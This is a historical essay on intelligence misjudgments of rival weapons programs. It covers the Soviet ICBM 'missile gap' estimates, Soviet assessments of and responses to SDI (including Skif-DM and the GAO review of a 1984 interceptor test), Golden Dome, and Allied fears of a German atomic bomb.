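The panel had expected 30 to 40 tests by July 1959 and found 25. It concluded that the pace was "deliberate", which contradicted the earlier belief in a crash program. But the panel did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6, because the tests were continuing and there was no sign of a successor. It thought there might be as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

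That reading of the evidence was sensible but wrong. The SS-6 worked well as a space rocket but was clumsy as a weapon. It needed a huge support site, and the crew could not leave its super-cold propellant in the missile for long. The CIA later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. Continued testing was just as consistent with that decision, which nobody in Washington knew about.

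### The estimate of February 1960

The agencies turned the panel's view into numbers in NIE 11-8-59, adopted in February 1960 and since published by the State Department as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*. Their range ran from the output of one factory to the output of two. They also relied on calculations of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would need for various purposes. The drafters warned in the foreword that these calculations were "especially sensitive" to differences between their own assumptions and those of Soviet planners. The method was much the same as for the Bison, but this time the analysts stated its weakness.

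The actual numbers come from later American analysis, which Parkinson and Potter set beside the forecasts.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 fell within the joint estimate's range, and both were at least 35 times too high. The Air Force differed from the joint estimate only for later years. The Army and Navy forecast 50 missiles for mid-1961 and 200 for mid-1963, which were also too high but much closer.

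In a briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Sherman Kent explained why analysts gave numbers despite having so little evidence. He was confident about the Soviet missile tests, which American sensors could follow. On production and deployment the evidence was "fragmentary and equivocal", and he would have preferred to give no figures. But he thought the agencies had to give them, because he regarded the ICBM as the one threat that the United States could not answer.

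### Khrushchev's boasts

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. In June, Proctor and Roland Inlow, the head of the CIA's missile branch, wrote a paper that accepted the claim as fact. Proctor's division had exposed the error in the bomber estimate, when he could check the Air Force's theory against tail numbers, but he had no comparable evidence for missiles.

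Khrushchev deliberately misled the Americans. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records, explains the boasts as a cover for weakness. In late 1959 Khrushchev chose to invest in missiles that would take years to arrive, cut other forces and spend more on consumer goods. He feared that the United States would take advantage if it knew how far behind he was. The historian John Prados added that the Soviet Union had recruited an American officer, William Whalen, who had access to the National Intelligence Estimates. If Khrushchev read them, he knew the bluff was working.

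Soviet deception helped convince Americans that there was a missile gap, but Soviet boasts would have been much less effective if American analysts had not already expected a large missile force.

### Service interests

The Air Force made the highest estimates. It would gain most from a large Soviet threat because it would get the bombers and missiles to meet it. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest estimates, and the CIA's fell in between. James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, argued that the Soviet Union sought decisive military superiority and would not be content with a force that could only deter attack.

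Stoertz knew some of these officers and thought most of them were sincere. Officers who had spent their careers in the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, believed that any great power would want a large intercontinental force. This mirror-imaging can bias an estimate without any dishonesty. But Stoertz thought the Air Force held on to its figures for too long.

Known interests also led people to dismiss the better numbers. Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA took the Army and Navy figures seriously, since both services stood to gain if the Air Force lost money. Navy intelligence also had a poor record, because its head had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

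In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites from a list that the Air Force had kept to itself. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed hundreds of thousands of construction workers. The CIA could explain the lack of photographs, since the U-2 had not covered much of the Soviet Union, but it could not explain why nobody had noticed so many workers.

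The disagreement nevertheless widened in the next estimate, in August 1960. For mid-1963, Dulles preferred a forecast of 400 missiles, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The dissenters added 36 footnotes.

### How the gap closed

Also in August 1960, the first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. That December another satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk in the north.

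In October a new Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Moscow radio announced that he had died in an air crash. Over the following months analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area, heard from agents about an explosion and tracked later launches. They worked out that the Soviet Union had a second type of ICBM, the SS-7, which used fuel that crews could store in the missile. The Hyland panel had relied on the assumption that no such successor existed.

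In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed yet but warned it would eventually be large. That June the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the force for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100. The Air Force insisted on at least 120, and the Army and Navy wrote "a few".

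Satellite photographs settled the question over the summer. Stoertz gave most weight to the discovery that launch sites in the field looked much like those at the test range. Analysts then knew what to look for, so they could treat the absence of such a site in an area as evidence that it held no missiles. On 21 September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963 (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*). The later count for mid-1963 was 91.

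The Air Force continued to dissent. In June 1961 it had forecast 1,450 Soviet ICBMs for 1966. The Soviet Union reached that number in 1971, after a period when American analysts' estimates were too low.

### What did the error cause?

Belief in a bomber gap added to the pressure for more American bombers. The strongest push came in the months after the 1955 air show, according to Arms Control Wonk. The U-2 photographs limited the effect by giving President Eisenhower grounds to refuse some of the requests.

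On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down Gary Powers's U-2, whose route was meant to cover suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter blame the missile gap controversy directly for the loss, which ended American flights over the Soviet Union three months before the first Corona satellite film came back.

The missile gap also became an issue in the 1960 election. In October John F. Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. He had grounds for concern, because the official forecast was still more than a hundred Soviet launchers for mid-1961. But Thielmann notes that he chose the Air Force's high numbers over the administration's. Eisenhower was more skeptical. Goodpaster had investigated the bomber gap for him and found that it rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. However, Eisenhower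 could not publicly cite the U-2 while it was secret.

When the administration lowered its forecast in January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that the new figures described what the Soviet Union would probably build, while the old ones had described what it could build. Stoertz recalled Symington replying that officials had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books. No source shows that the missile gap decided the very close 1960 election.

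The largest claim about the missile gap is that it produced the American missile build-up, above all Minuteman, an ICBM based in underground silos. Sputnik and the Soviet ICBM did lead the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, as Bird and Bird recount. Gresham writes that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted to match the new ICBM force to the Soviet one and had to rely on inflated figures from the Strategic Air Command, but Gresham's popular magazine history is thin evidence for how McNamara chose the number of missiles.

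The dates suggest that the mistaken belief in a missile gap does not fully explain the American missile buildup. U.S. intelligence agencies disproved the gap in September 1961, when they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for 1963. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. A government that only wanted to match the Soviet numbers would have stopped much sooner.

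Other arguments for a large force survived the correction. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, had argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that what mattered was how many American weapons would survive a first strike, not which side had more. Missiles in silos and on Polaris submarines addressed that worry whatever the totals were. But Kaplan found that RAND's analysts were working from the Air Force's estimates, so the argument depended partly on the gap. The analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 Soviet missiles, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

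American planners also had to order missiles years ahead, and both Penkovsky and the September estimate pointed to a larger Soviet force from late 1962. Kennedy had said that in an uncertain age he wanted "to err on the side of security", which is the reasoning behind a worst-case estimate. The gap therefore explains the missile programs' early speed and political support better than it explains the final number of Minutemen. According to Gresham, the Strategic Air Command had pressed for 10,000.

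Kennedy and McNamara later discussed the episode in a conversation that Kennedy secretly taped. McNamara blamed "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon" for creating a myth, and did not want to give such people grounds for another. Kennedy joked that he had helped spread it.

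## What did the Soviet Union think the Strategic Defense Initiative was for, and what did it build?

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983) proposed looking for ways to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached the United States, and he admitted the work might last beyond the end of the century. In 1984 the Pentagon turned the idea into a research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. Its engineers studied lasers, particle beams and small rocket interceptors, many of which would have to orbit the Earth.

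Soviet specialists had asked whether the Shuttle was secretly military. SDI was openly military, but its purpose was in doubt, because a shield can protect a country from an attack or from retaliation for launching one.

Reagan acknowledged that defenses paired with offensive systems "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". But in the same speech he promised to modernize American nuclear forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) estimates that he spent about 80 percent of the address arguing for rearming against the Soviet threat.

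### How a shield can help an attacker

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose that the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and that an American first strike would destroy 9,000 of them. One hypothetical American defense stops 80 percent of the warheads that arrive, and another stops at most 900.

| Soviet attack | Warheads launched | Get through with no defense | Get through if 80% are stopped | Get through if 900 are stopped |
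|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union strikes first | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 9,100 |
| Soviet Union retaliates after an American first strike | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

Neither defense would save the United States from a full Soviet attack, since 2,000 warheads are more than enough to destroy a country. Both would work much better against what remained of the Soviet force after an American missile strike. The second defense is nearly useless against the full attack in the first row but stops nine in ten warheads in the second row.

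Two hundred warheads would still be a catastrophe, so on these figures, no sane American leader would have a reason to attack. But the shield would make a crisis more dangerous, because a Soviet leader who thought war was coming could land 2,000 warheads by firing first and only 200 by waiting.

Soviet negotiators refused for years to cut their missiles while SDI went ahead because of the same arithmetic. If the Soviet Union halved its force to 5,000 and an American strike again destroyed nine warheads in ten, 500 would survive. The first defense would let 100 through and the second none. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, made this argument to the *New York Times* in October 1987, claiming that if both sides cut to 6,000 warheads, as they were then discussing, the United States could in theory build an effective shield.

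American intelligence agencies reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defenses. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (1983), they judged that Soviet leaders would probably not have high confidence in these defenses against a full-scale American attack, but would see "considerable value" in them against a weakened American retaliation after a successful Soviet first strike. The agencies based this assessment on information up to 15 February 1983, five weeks before Reagan's speech.

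The agencies had used almost the same words in October 1982, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982). The Soviet Union then had the world's only working missile defense, around Moscow. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited it to 100 launchers, and the agencies put the chance that Moscow would break out of the treaty in the 1980s at 10 to 30 percent. Army intelligence thought the chance was 10 percent or less. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the estimate might be too low, and the State Department's analysts doubted that any defense the Soviet Union could deploy in that decade would matter much. Moscow never broke out of the treaty. The agencies disagreed about Soviet plans and engineering, but none disputed that an imperfect missile defense helps the side that strikes first.

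### The first Soviet reaction

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs what they did next from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. Podvig notes that Reagan's speech came alongside a new generation of American missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, and shortly before the United States was due to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory with very little warning. To Soviet officials, the three together looked like a coordinated attempt to overturn the strategic balance.

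At first, however, the Soviet Union did very little. The Military Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons programs, held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American plan. In August the Soviet government proposed a treaty against space weapons and suspended its anti-satellite tests, but Podvig traces both steps to earlier policy. The Soviet Union did respond quickly to a weapon that already existed. In November 1984 the United States tested a fighter-launched anti-satellite missile for the second time, and two weeks later the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar missile unrelated to SDI.

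### Weapons that could strike the ground

Soviet diplomats avoided the name SDI and spoke of "space-strike weapons". Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that the term was more than propaganda and reflected Soviet officials' fear that weapons built to hit missiles from orbit could also hit the Soviet Union. He thinks historians have paid too little attention to this fear.

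A laser in orbit has to deliver a great deal of energy to a small spot to destroy a rising missile. Westwick's example is a 25-megawatt laser that puts about a kilojoule on each square centimeter. Aimed at the ground, it would easily set fire to anything that burns, with almost no warning. Physicists were also discussing nuclear bombs that channel their energy in one direction. In one scenario, a small bomb 36,000 km up would send out a microwave beam that wrecked electronics over an area larger than Moscow. Such an attack did not fit the usual rules of deterrence, since destroying New York would be hard to justify as a response to failed electronics in Moscow.

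In June 1985, three months after becoming Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that Washington was really developing a new offensive weapon that could carry out a disarming first strike almost instantly. He added that each side had to judge a weapon by its capabilities, not by the other's public statements about its mission. Reagan replied that the United States had no intention of using the program to gain any advantage.

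Some American scientists had reached the same conclusion as the Soviets. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped persuade Reagan to pursue missile defense, told him in 1982 that beam weapons in space could devastate large areas of enemy territory. In 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, of the think tank R&D Associates, calculated what a laser system big enough for missile defense would do if its owner turned it on cities. They worked out how much heat would reach the ground through a turbulent atmosphere and compared it with the heat needed to ignite common materials, including people's clothes. They concluded that a Soviet system of this kind could burn down an American city in minutes and that the United States could deter such an attack only by threatening to retaliate.

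The State Department asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In March 1986 the physicists Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin replied that lasers were an inefficient way to start fires and could not harm missile silos. Lasers would be more dangerous to aircraft or to submarines in port, and could blind people over large areas. But nuclear weapons did almost all of this better, so the committee thought the United States could credibly say that SDI had no offensive purpose. Reagan made this argument to Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit that October.

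That answer assumed that Soviet officials would also see no point in a weapon that was possible but inferior, but some of them did see a point. Those who feared such a weapon were right about the physics but wrong about American plans. They also overlooked how far off the weapons were, since nobody knew how to put such a laser in orbit or get its beam reliably through cloud. The fear came partly from mirror-imaging, as a Soviet design bureau had drawn up its own orbital battle stations, one of them intended to strike targets on the ground. According to Westwick, one of the main sources of the alarming theories was TsNIIMash, the institute that had decided the Shuttle was for testing beam weapons.

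### What the scientists advised and what industry built

Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a panel of scientists, officers and defense officials to assess beam weapons. The chairman was Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist who later advised Gorbachev. The panel's secret report concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers knew the difficulties because they had spent much of the 1970s trying to build a laser that could destroy warheads, and had given up in 1978. Velikhov and his colleagues also ran a public study group that worked with American scientists, and Podvig thinks its conclusions were close to those of the secret report.

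The report did not stop Soviet industry from asking for a similar program, partly because it also recommended further research. Soviet political and military leaders worried that missile defenses would destabilize the nuclear balance, but the ministries that built weapons did not normally consider such questions and saw an opportunity. M. I. Gerasev, of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, recalled that "zealots" arrived with large projects "expecting to be showered with funds".

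On 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large programs. Their stated aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a defense with layers on the ground and in space. The programs did not commit the country to deploying anything.

The Ministry of Radio Industry ran D-20, the program for ground-based defenses. Its core was a replacement for the missile defense system around Moscow, a project the government had first approved in 1978. D-20 also included Sambo, a defense for missile silos that would apparently have destroyed warheads with metal rods just before they landed.

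The other program, SK-1000, covered space and belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft. It included two projects under way since the 1970s, the laser spacecraft Skif and a system of orbiting interceptors, and two new anti-satellite projects. One, Kamin, would place mines in orbit. The other, Naryad-V, would launch interceptors on converted ICBMs. SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite then in development, as well as Buran and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the ministry added them because a program to answer SDI was a more reliable source of money.

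The July decision listed enough projects to match SDI in scale, but most were older or never got beyond research. Someone who knew only the list would have greatly overestimated how much the Soviet Union was doing in response to SDI.

CIA analysts received reports that Soviet institutes had been reorganized and that funding for "space defense" research had increased fivefold in 1984. But they wrote in *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) that they had no evidence of major new weapons purchases in response to SDI. Podvig's documents support their conclusion.

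Gorbachev received much more frightening advice than Velikhov's. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, quotes Soviet briefing material given to Gorbachev around the time of Reykjavik. According to this material, the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defenses, and full-scale American development of X-ray lasers and other beam weapons would come in the second half of the 1990s. Velikhov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet negotiators and military experts expected American weapons in space by 1990. Yonas knew that SDI had produced little. He suspects that the alarm came from Soviet arms makers, perhaps helped by false technical information that the CIA had planted, but he cannot show that it reached Gorbachev's advisers.

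### The flight of Skif-DM

The history of Skif shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. Engineers began work on it in 1976 as an anti-satellite laser, and by 1984 they still had no laser suitable for space. The ministry told them to build a demonstration craft with a weaker one. After the decision of July 1985, the ministry wanted something in orbit by 1986, so the engineers prepared a mock-up, Skif-DM, to fly on the first Energia rocket.

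Skif-DM was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons. By the autumn of 1986 it was more than a dummy and was meant to release targets, track them with a radar and a low-power laser, and test an exhaust system that would keep a future gas-powered laser from pushing the craft around as it fired.

Gorbachev was by then asking Reagan to keep SDI out of space. In February 1987 the Soviet officials in charge of the flight cancelled the target experiment and the exhaust test. According to Yonas, Gorbachev announced when he visited the launch site in May that there would be no launch, then changed his mind after a briefing that evening. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved the launch at the last moment.

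Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well. Because of a guidance fault, Skif-DM was facing the wrong way when it fired its own engines to enter orbit, and it fell into the Pacific. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved the Soviet Union from a diplomatic setback, since a working Skif-DM would have undermined the Soviet campaign against weapons in space even with its experiments cancelled. Engineers had stopped work on the next craft by September.

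If the flight had succeeded, American officials might well have taken it as proof that the Soviet Union was ahead in space weapons. They had their own suspicions about Soviet beam weapons, and visitors to a Soviet laser site checked those suspicions in 1989.

### Cheaper answers

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. Two days later, on 14 October 1986, the Politburo asked the defense ministry and industry to speed up work on ways of defeating an American missile defense.

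The Defense Council saw the results in July 1987. One program, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help missiles get through American defenses. Engineers studied faster-burning engines, which would give space weapons less time to attack a rising missile, and coatings that absorbed heat. They also proposed spinning missiles so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. Another design gave the heavy SS-18 missile eight second stages, so that it would split into eight targets early in flight, while American interceptors were still trying to reach it.

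The second program, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the shield's satellites. An orbiting defense needs many expensive satellites that follow predictable paths, and Soviet engineers had been practicing satellite interception since the 1960s.

Most of these measures used proven technology. Soviet planners estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, because SK-1000 contained most of the Soviet space program. Podvig (2013) applied the 5 percent figure to countermeasures in general, but the estimate he later cited covers only the attack on satellites.

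The CIA's analysts gave much higher figures for several possible responses. They estimated that building enough extra ICBMs to overwhelm a shield would cost about 73 billion rubles over ten years, roughly twice what they already expected Moscow to spend on those missiles. A fleet of bombers and cruise missiles to fly under the shield would cost 33 billion, and a ground-based defense of key targets across the Soviet Union about 50 billion. They thought a limited response would have only a modest effect on the economy, but that anything larger would be harder than Soviet officials claimed. Both sides could be right, because the CIA was estimating the cost of weapons in large numbers, while the Soviet programs were mostly still in research and design.

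The Soviet Union put none of the missile countermeasures into service, because it had designed them for use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. In April 1991 it deployed an improved anti-satellite weapon that stayed in service until 1993. Naryad-V made one test flight.

The longest-lasting project was a gliding warhead called Albatros. It would fly most of the way inside the atmosphere, too low for defenses designed to hit warheads in space. Podvig notes that the bureau that designed Albatros was the only Soviet missile bureau with no new ICBM in development, and that the project was its way to get one. Engineers flew the glider in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile-defense plan.

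### Did the Pentagon stage a test to deceive Moscow?

In June 1984 an Army interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead over the Pacific by flying into it. This was the last of four tests in the Homing Overlay Experiment, and the first three had failed. Nine years later the *New York Times* reported, on the word of four unnamed former Reagan officials, that the success was faked. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* summarized the allegations that SDI officials had rigged the test and faked other data to mislead the Soviet Union, that the Soviets had spent tens of billions of dollars in response, and that the false results had also helped persuade Congress to pay for the program.

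Army officials denied it, though Aviation Week (1993) reported that they admitted some of their actions could be misinterpreted. Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to investigate. The GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a deception plan to make a near miss look like a hit and so influence what Moscow believed about American defenses. The plan covered the first two tests, in 1983, but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third.

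The auditors found that the 1984 collision was real. The interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor, without a beacon on the target, and the impact, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. But the Army had made the target easier for the sensor to see. The auditors thought this was reasonable, given the doubts about the sensor. The Defense Department had not told Congress about the change to the target or about the deception plan.

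The newspaper was therefore right that officials had planned to deceive Moscow, but wrong about the test that mattered. The larger claim that deception drove Soviet spending has little support. In Podvig's account, neither the Velikhov commission nor the decision of July 1985 depended on the test. The interceptor was also a rocket, while the Soviet assessment was mainly about beam weapons.

### Did SDI hasten the end of the Cold War?

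The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed" Soviet leaders who already knew their system needed reform "over the edge". The argument is that SDI threatened them with a race in computers, sensors and advanced manufacturing, where they were weakest, and that they chose to end the contest. Before he left for Reykjavik, Gorbachev similarly warned that the Soviet Union would lose a new arms race because it was already at the limit of its possibilities. CIA analysts also thought that a large response to SDI would take microelectronics and modern machine tools away from Gorbachev's plans for industry.

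Velikhov called the claim that SDI mattered to the Soviet collapse "a kind of a historic injustice", and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, called it nonsense. Both had argued against SDI from the start, so neither is neutral, but Podvig's documents support them on spending. The most expensive Soviet projects existed before SDI, and few of the new ones got beyond plans on paper. In the internal discussions he has seen, cost became prominent only in about 1988, after the main decisions. Podvig cautions that figures for Soviet military spending are very unreliable, so he relies on what the Soviet Union built and flew.

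The timing also fits poorly with Gaddis's view. The Soviet Union agreed in November 1984 to return to arms talks, before its military and industry had specifically studied what SDI might do. SDI then prevented an agreement at Reykjavik. It also did not discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles, since Soviet engineers responded by designing missiles that could get past a shield.

Podvig explains Gorbachev's insistence on limits differently. Gorbachev wanted to cut nuclear weapons, but his arms industry used SDI to justify its own projects and told him that cuts were impossible while SDI continued. An American promise to keep SDI in the laboratory would have helped him restrain that industry. Yonas suggests that Gorbachev was most afraid of the coming launch of Skif-DM, but this is a guess about his state of mind, and the launch was still seven months away.

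In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one at their Washington summit that December. Many accounts credit the change to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from nearly seven years of internal exile and told a Moscow forum that SDI would not work and that tying the treaty to it was a mistake. Podvig argues that planned countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to accept cuts. The Defense Council did not see those plans until July, so they explain the December summit better than Gorbachev's decision in February.

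The CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, written shortly before the summit, predicted that Moscow would still demand clear limits on SDI before it actually reduced its long-range missiles. Westwick finds that the Soviets kept up this demand until 1989, and that Gorbachev was still objecting in May 1988 that space weapons could hit targets on Earth. By the time Soviet negotiators gave way, Congress was cutting SDI's budget and the Pentagon had turned from beams to small orbiting interceptors that could not threaten the ground. GAO put the program's cost at more than $30 billion by 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the end of the Star Wars era.

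The claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is therefore weak. It is more plausible that fear of a wider technological race made Gorbachev keener to end the Cold War. But SDI was only one part of that race, and it initially made him hold back arms cuts he wanted.

### Golden Dome

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "The Iron Dome for America", that revived the idea of a missile shield for the whole country, against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. It called for interceptors in orbit and for ways to defeat missiles before launch. The administration renamed the project Golden Dome, and in May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term.

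In a joint statement on 8 May 2025, Russia and China raised familiar objections, calling the project deeply destabilizing and accusing Washington of denying the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had strong offensive implications. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States and a reason to resume talks on strategic stability. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that American preparations to put interceptors in space could undo the offer, much as Gorbachev had tied missile cuts to SDI.

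Both countries were building weapons that could evade a shield long before Golden Dome. Russia put a gliding warhead called Avangard, a descendant of Albatros, into service in December 2019. Putin had presented it in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In October 2025 he announced a long test flight of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that he says no defense can stop, but Russia had unveiled it in 2018.

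In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had sent a gliding weapon around the Earth and then down toward a target, a route that could avoid American defenses facing north. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the flight was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

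## Which other weapons programs began as answers to a misread threat?

Fear of a rival's program helped start or speed up America's atomic bomb, its missiles with several warheads, and its research on beam weapons. The rival programs were real in all three cases, but American officials misjudged their progress or purpose. The evidence that this mistake drove the American response is strong for the atomic bomb, mixed for the missiles, and weak for the beam weapons.

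### German fission research and the Manhattan Project

German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. A neutron can split the nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and each split releases energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor runs this chain reaction slowly, to generate electricity or drive a submarine, while a bomb runs it all at once. By mid-1940, physicists in several countries had realized that a reactor might also turn common uranium into plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. An outsider who learned of a German reactor project therefore could not tell from that alone whether Germany wanted power or a weapon.

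The Allies had several signs of German interest. Soon after the war began, the German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, and its Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for the United States. The Germans also had a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which one kind of reactor needs, and they quickly rebuilt it after an Allied raid damaged it, according to HistoryNet.

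Refugee scientists were the first to warn of a German atomic bomb, among them Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in America. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that American fear of such a bomb peaked in mid-1942. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due.

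Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He reasoned that German physicists were as able as American ones and had probably started earlier. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but notes that it also served his aim of speeding up the American program.

The Americans moved from research to production that summer. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Within two years the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, was making plutonium in large reactors at Hanford, Washington.

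The German program, meanwhile, was faltering. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, which left the Germans dependent on scarce heavy water. That December, as the German advance stalled outside Moscow, an army official told the research institutes that he could justify uranium work only if it was certain to yield an application soon. The army then cut its funding and handed control to a civilian research council (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). According to *Selling Uranium* (Walker 2024), it did so because Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to influence the outcome of the war.

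In June 1942, the month of Compton's memo, the German project's leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer offered to support a small reactor as a possible source of electricity. Heisenberg thought that Germany's enemies probably couldn't build a bomb during the war either. Through mirror-imaging, Compton wrongly assumed that the Germans would find a bomb as feasible as he did, and the Germans wrongly assumed that the Americans would find it as difficult as they did.

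Heisenberg's motives are harder to establish. In *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, Gottstein (2016) argues that Heisenberg neither sabotaged a bomb nor tried to build one, and was relieved when the government dropped the idea as too slow and expensive. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg for two decades and partly relies on what Heisenberg told him in 1969. He draws on the same recollections to describe Heisenberg's visit to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Heisenberg said he had wanted to ask whether physicists everywhere might agree not to build such weapons, but hinted so cautiously, for fear of the Gestapo, that Bohr broke off the conversation. Bohr suspected him of seeking help with a German bomb. Bohr wrote his account at least 16 years later, in letters he never sent.

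The Allies learned gradually that the German bomb project was going nowhere. The British had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. They reached this conclusion by the end of 1943, partly because they could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the industry that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He pointed to reports that Germany had enough raw material and to German scientists' early interest.

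Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing troops to find German scientists and laboratories, reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The Germans had placed several leading physicists at the university there. The physicists refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. An American team then found Heisenberg's last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, at Haigerloch in southern Germany.

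By then the American program no longer depended on the German threat. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of them that it had been in one. Wellerstein describes a gradual change of purpose, from a deterrent against a German bomb to a weapon for use against Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once the German threat had faded. Four decades later, in 1985, he recalled that his reason for being there had gone, but a biographer has suggested that other reasons contributed.

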